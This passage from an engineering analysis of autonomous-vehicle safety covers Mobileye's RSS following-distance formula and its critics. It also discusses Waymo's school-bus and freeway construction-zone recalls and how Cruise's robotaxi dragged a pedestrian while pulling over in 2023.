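| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1.8 s | 1,740 |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m | 2.0 s | 1,590 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 3.1 s | 1,080 |
| Front car stops instantly | 81.5 m | 4.1 s | 830 |

So a designer could shorten the gap by 20 metres just by assuming better brakes. The proof would still be valid, but the car might be less safe. If the rear car follows at 36.3 metres but can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at 12.7 m/s (46 km/h), even though it obeyed the distance rule throughout.

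Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof "breaks" if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, and the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. Assuming a very high maximum would cover nearly every car on the road but, as the last row of the table suggests, would force everyone to drive as if the car in front were standing still. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

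### Hills, ice and unequal brakes

The most detailed criticism is in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, helped to fund and write. The paper confirms the formula for common situations and then examines what happens to its inputs on real roads.

On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. A 10% gradient takes about 1 m/s² off the braking of both cars in the example, which increases the minimum gap from 56.5 to 73 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car and have less left to slow it. Brakes also work less well when they overheat or get wet. Two cars on the same stretch of road may not have the same grip, since the front car's tyres may be on a cleared track through the snow while the rear car's are on ice slightly to one side.

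The front car's braking is just as uncertain. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1g (9.8 m/s²), but some with better tyres or brakes may do so. The 8 m/s² in the example is below 1g.

Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses, and they supply an extra term for these cases. The formula compares only where the two vehicles come to rest, which is enough when the front one has the stronger brakes, as the 2017 proof assumes. Suppose instead that a car braking at 8 m/s² follows a lorry braking at 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum gap of 1.25 metres. But the car closes by 3 metres during its response time and by another 4.5 metres before its speed falls to the lorry's, so it needs 7.5 metres to avoid hitting the lorry while both are still moving.

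No single set of values can cover all these conditions and still be practical. For two cars at 25 m/s, the calculated gap ranges from 1.4 metres, behind a vehicle with very poor braking, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. The proposed solution divides the operating domain into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, each with its own limits and proof. The car would use weather, maps and other evidence to decide which region it was in.

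This confines the uncertainty to one question, which is easier to test than a dozen, but does not remove it. A car that mistakes an icy road for a dry one will apply a correct proof to the wrong road conditions. Koopman and colleagues accept this but still prefer their approach to picking a "worst case" that is only probably true, which they think "simply buries the problem".

### Cut-ins and the question of fault

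A careful driver can keep a safe gap until someone else moves into it. RSS forbids reckless cut-ins, but only the driver cutting in can obey that rule. If a car 30 metres ahead in the next lane drifts across, RSS first requires that car to stop moving sideways. If it keeps drifting, the car behind must take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its obligations to other cars. If it can't, the two may collide, and RSS holds the driver who cut in responsible.

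*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes using a simulator to search for driving failures. In some of the collisions found, the driverless car's behaviour counted as proper under RSS at every step. The theorem still holds, because it rules out collisions only if everyone follows the rules. But these collisions show that RSS enforces a boundary between blameworthy and blameless driving, while a passenger may care more about whether there is a crash.

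Mobileye has invited outsiders to identify any scenario that a car using RSS could not handle. Its defence on cut-ins is essentially that a car leaving enough room for every possible wrong move by other drivers could not drive at all. That is a persuasive answer to a demand for absolute safety, but there are options between RSS and absolute safety. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* compares RSS and the models in UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated driving, with human drivers recorded on motorways. It found that the UN requirements don't always account for a driver's ability to prevent an accident by driving defensively. The paper's own model reproduces that ability by slowing gently and earlier.

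### When the sensors are wrong

The formula also needs the true distance and speeds. If the car in the first example reads a 50-metre gap as 56.5 metres and the front car then brakes fully, the rear car will hit it at 26 km/h. Koopman and colleagues point out that filtering the data cannot eliminate the chance of a misleading run of readings, and that a moving car has little time to collect more readings.

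Mobileye replies that perception and driving decisions are different problems. Whether there was a car ahead is a matter of fact, so engineers can measure how often the sensors miss one. Mobileye uses one perception system based on cameras and another based on radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If each system missed one critical object in 10,000, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same object once in 100 million. But conditions such as heavy snow can affect both systems at once, so the misses may not be independent.

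A gate with its own perception system can also intervene falsely. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reviews such designs, in which the gate may brake for a "ghost" object that only it has detected. One remedy is to give the gate's detections to the main planner as well, so that the planner avoids the ghost and the fallback is not needed. However, this makes the two systems less separate, and a shared mistake becomes more likely.

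### Over-caution and traffic flow

At 56.5 metres, the rear car is 2.8 seconds behind the front one. Under the two-second rule it would follow at 40 metres, and a lane could carry 1,600 cars an hour instead of 1,170. On those assumptions, RSS reduces the lane's capacity by about a quarter, although the version with a faster response barely reduces it.

These figures describe steady traffic. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), which models roads shared by automated and human-driven cars, identifies two ways in which automated cars affect flow, through their normal gap and through their response to disturbances, such as a car ahead slowing down. A large gap may therefore reduce capacity but help keep traffic stable, so the table is not enough to determine how RSS would affect a busy motorway.

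*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) argues that RSS need not hold up traffic, because it acts only when a car is about to enter a dangerous situation rather than lowering speeds everywhere. Mobileye adds that society already trades some safety for convenience. For example, drivers on a street lined with parked cars don't slow to a crawl in case a child runs out, although that would be safest.

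*SafetyNet* (2021) measured both sides of this trade-off in simulation, but only for one car's behaviour and not for the flow of traffic around it. It used a rule-based fallback, different from RSS, that replaced a learned planner's route if, for example, the route left the road or came too close to another vehicle. The fallback cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, and increased passive driving by 29.5%. Harsh braking fell by 92%, which is some evidence that a gate need not make a car jerky. The increase in passive driving was still a drawback, and the results don't show how much it would affect the drivers behind.

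### IEEE 2846: a standard for assumptions

If safety depends on assumptions, regulators and buyers need to know what a manufacturer has assumed. IEEE (2022), an engineering standards body, published IEEE 2846 for this purpose. For a set of driving scenarios, the standard lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that a safety model must take into account, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It applies to any safety model, not only RSS. An amendment, which IEEE (2026) lists among its latest publications, adds more scenarios and kinds of road user.

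The standard does not specify how hard to assume the car in front will brake. IEEE has issued separate guidance on finding suitable values, and *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived some from recorded traffic for four scenarios. Each value has a measurable rate of occurrence, so readers can check the choice, but this also means that some drivers will exceed the limit, the problem Koopman and colleagues raised.

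IEEE's working group places errors in perception and prediction outside the scope of IEEE 2846 and says that compliance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard does not specify how to check compliance or how the automated car should behave. Two compliant cars could therefore still be unsafe together. ISO 21448 deals more directly with wrongly set boundaries. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes that standard's subject as hazards from functions that are "correct but inadequate".

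Mobileye itself now puts more weight on disclosure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, ask for a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers. They also want companies to eliminate unreasonable risk and disclose where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

### Use around learned planners

RSS is easy to add to a planner that nobody can verify. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes it as the switching rule in a Simplex architecture, with the proper response as the fallback. The planner regains control once the car has some margin beyond the safe distance. Mobileye bases its cars' driving decisions on RSS, and the system it sells for driverless vehicles is widely used for testing. Mobileye (2026) reports that it accounts for more than 60% of Germany's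 valid permits for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within a set operating domain.

A learned planner may work badly with a gate that was absent during its training. It can keep proposing an action that the gate rejects, so the car switches back and forth between the planner's action and the gate's. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proposes passing every action through the gate during training, then using the same gate on the road. The paper proves that the planner can then reach the best performance available to a safe system. The proof requires that the gate keep the system in the safe set, so it depends on all the gate's assumptions about brakes and friction.

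Some experimental evidence suggests that a gate can help with the task itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) put a filter around a learned planner for a drifting car. The filter reduced the average sideways error by 26% and the average heading error by about 42%, though the car held its target speed slightly less accurately. Drifting has a precise path to follow, and the filter helped by preventing large departures from it. The benefit may not carry over to following a car in traffic, where the gate and the planner target different gaps.

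Other researchers put RSS inside the learned component. *SafeCast* (2025) uses RSS limits to train a model that predicts how nearby vehicles will move, and infers their braking and acceleration limits from their past movements. This makes the predictions more realistic and less cautious, but the limits are not a hard gate, because nothing outside the model enforces them. Drivers also rarely brake as hard as they can, so a limit inferred from their past braking may underestimate how hard they would brake in an emergency.

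*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that send part of their computing to a remote computer. Any delay in the connection adds to the response time. In the original example, each extra tenth of a second adds about 3.3 metres to the minimum gap, so the car has to leave more room or slow down when the delay increases.

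## Waymo and stopped school buses: one rule overriding another

RSS needs only distances, speeds and a few assumed limits on braking and acceleration. Other traffic rules depend on what people are doing, such as whether a school bus is letting children off or a police officer has closed the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has to build such judgements into its driverless cars. In autumn 2025, some of these cars began driving past stopped school buses because a rule about not blocking buses had overridden the rule about waiting for them.

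### A learned driver and a separate check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a learned model that generates trajectories (the car's planned movements) and a separate onboard "validation layer" that verifies them. One part of the model combines camera, radar and lidar data to identify the objects around the car. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes and can, for example, prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane is clear. Both parts feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them.

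The model also represents vehicles and lanes explicitly, so a check can compare a proposed path with them while the car is moving. This gives the design an advantage over a single network that turns camera images straight into steering commands.

Waymo's validation layer checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it acts as "a hard backstop" when a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

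Both descriptions can be true if "hard" means that the driving model cannot override a refusal. The X-62A's safety trips are hard in the same sense, but they compare flight measurements with set limits. A check on traffic law has to interpret the scene first, which for the school-bus rule means recognising a school bus and telling whether its red lights are flashing. If the check misses one flashing bus in a thousand, the car may drive past that bus however strictly the layer enforces the rule.

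Waymo's World Decoder contributes to both the plan and the check, so one bad prediction could affect both. Gao and colleagues describe this shared-fault problem for robots.

### How a new prediction method changed an old rule

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus and remain stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo explained what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

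Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Its software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

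A simplified version of the rule shows how this can happen. Let q(s) be the software's estimate, in situation s, of the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. Suppose the car moves off whenever

q(s) > θ,

even in front of a flashing school bus. If the threshold θ is 0.5 and the old prediction method gives 0.2 for a car waiting at a bus stop, the car stays where it is. If the new method gives 0.6, the car drives on. Nobody has edited the rule or the threshold, but the rule now permits something that it used to prevent. The numbers are invented, and Waymo's actual rule may take another form.

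The new predictions may have been no less accurate overall. A school bus at a stop will soon pull away, and a model that correctly predicted this might give a higher value of q than one that predicted the bus would stay parked. More accurate predictions could therefore make the car behave worse.

Engineers have to recheck such a rule each time they retrain the model that supplies its input, because retraining can change when the rule applies. The feature's harmless record with the old prediction method was weak evidence of how it would behave with the new one.

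The recall report does not mention the validation layer, so it is unclear why a layer that checks traffic law let these trajectories through. The layer may have ranked the rules the same way, received the same mistaken estimate, or not covered this law, and each of these problems would need a different correction.

### Finding the fault and reversing the priority

Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, which the company later identified as the first known case.

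A more conspicuous incident happened in Atlanta the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

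Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Every affected car had the correction by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. The recall, filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

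The remedy changed the car's priorities so that the need to avoid blocking another vehicle no longer outranks the need to wait for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. In the simplified version, q(s) no longer affects what the car does in front of such a bus, and Waymo could change its prediction method again without reintroducing this problem. The car still has to recognise the bus and its signals.

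A fixed ranking can also produce awkward results. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a school bus, the car delays the ambulance by staying still but could endanger a child by moving forward. The remedy gives priority to "appropriately" remaining stationary, which leaves Waymo to decide when that is appropriate.

### Violations in Austin after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, uses cameras on its buses to record passing cars. By late November 2025, it had documented 19 incidents involving Waymo cars and had asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025).

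The district proposed a much coarser gate that needed a clock and a map of the area but no ability to recognise a bus. It would have prevented almost every violation, but it would also have blocked many harmless journeys. Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and declined to suspend the service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

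The violations continued. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, on a 1 December video of a Waymo car passing a bus while students were getting on. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

The best-documented case is from 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent an automatic question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the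 car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The ranking of rules may have worked as intended. A rule that keeps the car stopped for an active school bus does not apply if a remote worker answers "No" when asked whether the bus is active. The worker had in effect become part of the monitor, so a single mistaken answer was enough to let the car go. Waymo could have required a second opinion, or kept the car waiting for as long as its own cameras showed an extended stop arm. Either change would also make the car wait longer at buses that were inactive.

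Education Week (2026) reports that the district's count had risen to 23 violations by late January. The first 19 occurred over roughly three months of term, and the next four over about two months that included the Christmas holiday. If those counts are complete, violations had become less frequent but had not stopped.

The counts also suggest that this fault did not cause all the incidents. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it across all its cities, while Austin alone had recorded 19 incidents by late November. Some incidents may not have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause, which a change in priorities would not correct.

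### Waymo's safety record and the comparison with human drivers

Waymo defends itself partly by pointing to the absence of collisions at school buses. In the recall report, the company points out that its systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The January incident somewhat supports that comparison, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

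Waymo also cites its wider record, claiming a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If these figures are right, taking the cars off the road could cause more injuries than it prevents.

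That is a serious argument against a broad suspension, but the figures do not show that the cars are safe around school buses, because they cover all driving and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of it. Detecting pedestrians also does not fully replace waiting, since a sensor may not detect a child hidden by the bus. The law protects that child by requiring cars to stay stopped whether or not anyone is visible.

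Waymo's August release put the same fault into thousands of cars, whereas one person's bad habit affects one car. The company could also correct the whole fleet within two weeks, which no authority could do with human drivers.

Waymo's claim of no collisions applies only to the school-bus fault. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

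### RQ26006: did the remedy work?

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, a formal review of whether Waymo's recall fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. The query will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

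The filing, RQ26006, refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says that "a majority" came after 17 November 2025. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the filing, notes that the total is not public.

The majority of incidents came after the update, which shows that the problem continued but not how much the update reduced it, because the two periods differ greatly in length. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks. The corrected software had been in use for about 50 weeks when the query opened, perhaps 38 of them in term time. If the cars had caused one incident a week before the update and a quarter as many afterwards, there would have been nine incidents in the first period and nine or ten in the second. Growth in the fleet would add more to the second period.

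Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. A better measure would be the share of encounters with active school buses in which the car stayed stopped, which Waymo is well placed to calculate from its driving logs.

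### Another priority fault, in freeway construction zones

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* notes that Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction areas.

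NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. For instance, a car might enter a closed lane to avoid a hazard in its own. As with the school buses, a reasonable rule could lead the car somewhere dangerous by overriding another.

The recall covers 3,871 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Much of that software predates the public freeway service, so the weakness could have gone unnoticed for years. In the school bus case, a new prediction method exposed a fault in how the software ranked its rules. Extending public service to freeways may have exposed a similar fault, by putting the cars more often in places where the ranking mattered.

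The June remedy raised the priority of construction zones over other freeway hazards and improved the cars' ability to recognise them. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This last change is useful because the car can act without being certain. It loses a little time if there is no construction zone, but the lower speed reduces the harm if it fails to confirm a real one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned works and to let remote staff help more. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

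The closures remained a problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November covering all 4,488 vehicles in its driverless fleet. It was still working on a permanent remedy and said none of these incidents had caused a collision or injury.

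### When police signals replace the usual rules

One of the incidents that concerned California's regulators involved a "traffic break", in which a police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that workers can clear something from the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A Waymo car tried to get past and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

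Most drivers would understand that they should stay behind the police car, even if they had never seen a traffic break. A check based on road markings and speed limits might allow the car to overtake a slow vehicle where there was space. It would need another rule that police instructions take precedence, and some way to recognise weaving as an instruction. Waymo intends the vision-language model to help with such scenes, but describes models of this kind as too slow for real-time control.

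Waymo's second recall on 19 November dealt with officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that the car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. An order to stop remains in force even if a lorry passes between the driver and the officer, so the software has to remember the last instruction and obey it until the officer gives another. A check that uses only the current scene will miss an order given before the officer was hidden. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

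### The freeway ban as a coarser gate

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited the attempt to pass the police and a separate incident in which three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 despite earlier restrictions and corrective action.

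Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere but continued its service on ordinary streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

A ban on freeways is a gate on the operating domain. To obey it, a car needs to know which roads are freeways, and it can get that from a map far more reliably than it can interpret a line of cones through a camera. But the ban is a false intervention on every trip that could have used a freeway safely. Some of those trips will take longer, and the cars will meet more pedestrians and junctions, so the ban moves some of the risk to other roads rather than removing it.

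Waymo had used a similar measure earlier in the year for flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how cars on faster roads might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. While working on a permanent correction, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Such restrictions work only if the forecast or map shows the danger before the car arrives, but they can protect passengers while engineers fix how the cars themselves respond to flooding.

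Even a simple limit can conflict with other rules. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the police divert traffic onto a freeway where it is not allowed to drive. Following the police would break the car's operating limit, but staying off the freeway could block the diversion. Waymo would have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, or give the car a safe place to stop and wait for help.

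Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The 11 closed-lane incidents occurred over 40 days. By a rough calculation, if incidents were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, Waymo would need 11 days without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and about 109 days to show a ten-fold improvement. The real requirement could be higher, because several cars sometimes entered the same closure. Waymo cannot collect this driverless experience during the ban, so it will have to rely at first on simulation, closed tracks or, where regulators permit it, tests with a person at the wheel.

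## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a fallback that made things worse

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Like the Waymo cars that drove past school buses because one rule outranked another, it moved when it should have stayed still, but in this case pulling over was the fallback.

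Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the analysis along with a law firm's investigation of how the company had dealt with regulators.

### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 pm, the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. Both set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

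The table gives times relative to when the robotaxi hit her. Most of the figures are Exponent's, but the first two speeds come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which merges the timelines in Cruise's two reports.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
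| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet before the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | rising to 7.7 mph |
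| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers another stop | slowing |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, 20 feet further on | 0 mph |

The main figures are consistent. A car travelling at 18.4 to 19.1 mph covers about 21.5 feet in 0.78 seconds. The car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet in seven seconds, an average of only 2 mph, so it can have reached 7.7 mph only briefly. The one inconsistency is when the Nissan's brake lights came on. Exponent's summary puts this 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but the detailed analysis puts it about 1.8 seconds after, when she had already come off the roof.

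### Could the robotaxi have missed her?

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had ordered braking by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. It ordered braking half a second too late. Exponent concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before she landed.

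The software had tracked the pedestrian for half a minute, and almost five seconds before impact its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while she was crossing its lane, since California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. Braking from 13.5 mph would have taken little more than half the distance needed from 18.4 mph.

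A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. The robotaxi compares much less favourably with a human driver after its first stop. According to Exponent, an attentive driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

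### How the software chose to pull over

Once the software detected a collision, it estimated its severity and chose how to stop. The estimate depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it, and other factors that Cruise redacted. The possible responses included an emergency stop, in which the car would stay where it was, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it would move to the edge of the road, away from traffic.

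For this purpose, the software separated motor vehicles and other large objects from everything else, which it treated as vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians or cyclists. It had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, but this did not change its response, because it treated an unidentified object as a person too.

The software misjudged where the car had hit her. It determined this from where it had been tracking her just before impact. The woman was lying face down close to the car, out of view of the lidar sensors except for one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It rated this as less severe than a frontal one, so the car pulled over instead of staying still.

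The second mistake was in the robotaxi's map. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the requirement for an outermost lane stop. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for a better place to stop. Cruise had programmed its cars to search for up to 100 feet.

The car stopped after 20 feet because of a safeguard meant for mechanical faults. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel was no longer turning at the same speed as the others. The software treated the mismatch as a loss of driving ability and ended the manoeuvre. Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that the response to that kind of fault was to slow down gradually. The car took another three seconds to come to rest.

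Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The protocol did what its designers intended for a side impact. This case involves at least two of the six boundary errors described at the start. The fallback was unsuitable, and the quantity used to select it was badly chosen, because the software relied on which side of the car had been struck when it mattered more whether anyone was underneath.

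If the software could not identify what it had hit, it was designed to treat the object as a person, but the published parts of the analysis describe no similar rule for when it could not locate the person. If it had defaulted to a frontal impact whenever the tracking was poor, the robotaxi would have stayed still. Engineers could look for such gaps through fault injection, in this case by deliberately giving the software a wrong impact location.

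The protocol also made little use of sensor data from after the impact. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Two seconds into the pull-over, the traction control reacted as her body resisted the car's movement. A rule that cancelled the manoeuvre at any such sign would have shortened the dragging, but it would also have left some cars stopped in traffic because of a pothole or a patch of oil.

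### Why pulling over is often sensible

If another driver scrapes a robotaxi's door at low speed, the robotaxi should usually pull over, because staying in a traffic lane blocks the vehicles behind it and risks a second collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says that the company's cars would pull over after many collisions and remain stationary after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

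Cruise also had reason to worry about blocking roads. Smart Cities Dive reports that complaints about stranded cars began almost as soon as Cruise's San Francisco service started in 2022, and that people also accused the cars of obstructing emergency vehicles. Koopman speculates, plausibly, that this criticism encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

The industry calls the state that a fallback should reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the name implies too much safety, since the risk need not be the lowest possible. A car stopped across a fire station's exit could meet the definition. J3016 also states that it does not set safety requirements.

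Cruise used several versions of this condition for equipment faults, depending on how well the car could still drive. With a minor fault, the car could finish its trip. With a more serious one, it would pull over somewhere safe. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and if it had lost the whole system, it would stop quickly in its lane. This scale is reasonable for equipment faults, but after a collision a car may still drive perfectly well while someone is trapped beneath it.

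Stopping can also be dangerous. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) closed an investigation into Cruise cars that had braked too hard or become stuck. Hard braking contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. None of the stuck cars the agency reviewed had caused a crash or an injury, and it found the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped and whether its hazard lights came on. The findings on stuck cars support staying put, although they would not reveal harm to a patient whose ambulance arrived late.

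A simple comparison shows why the choice depends on the place. Let p be the probability that someone is under or against the car, D the harm that moving would do to that person, and B the harm from staying put. If an ordinary pull-over is otherwise harmless, moving is better only when

p × D < B.

Suppose that dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a quiet street for a few minutes. The car should then move only if it is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is there. The ratio is invented, but with any reasonable one the car would need to be highly certain. On an unlit motorway, where a lorry might hit a stationary car at full speed, staying put is much more harmful, so the car could justifiably move on weaker evidence.

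### Waiting for a person to look

The robotaxi could also have waited. It stopped for only a twentieth of a second before starting to pull over, too soon for anyone to advise it. Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. Koopman argues that a brief wait would have been justified despite public pressure to keep roads clear. Waiting ten seconds on a city street does little harm, and it would have given the staff time to see the video.

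Remote operators might still have made a mistake, as one did when a Waymo car sent a query about a school bus in Austin. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Cruise still first classed the crash as a minor collision, apparently because of how remote assistance had described it. A safer design would keep the car still until someone had confirmed that the space around and under it was clear, so it would not move if nobody replied or the connection dropped.

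A safety driver would have been a stronger safeguard. Koopman believes that one could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before the first impact. The X-62A keeps a pilot on board for similar reasons, but a company that wants to run a driverless service cannot rely on this.

### The recall and the lost weeks

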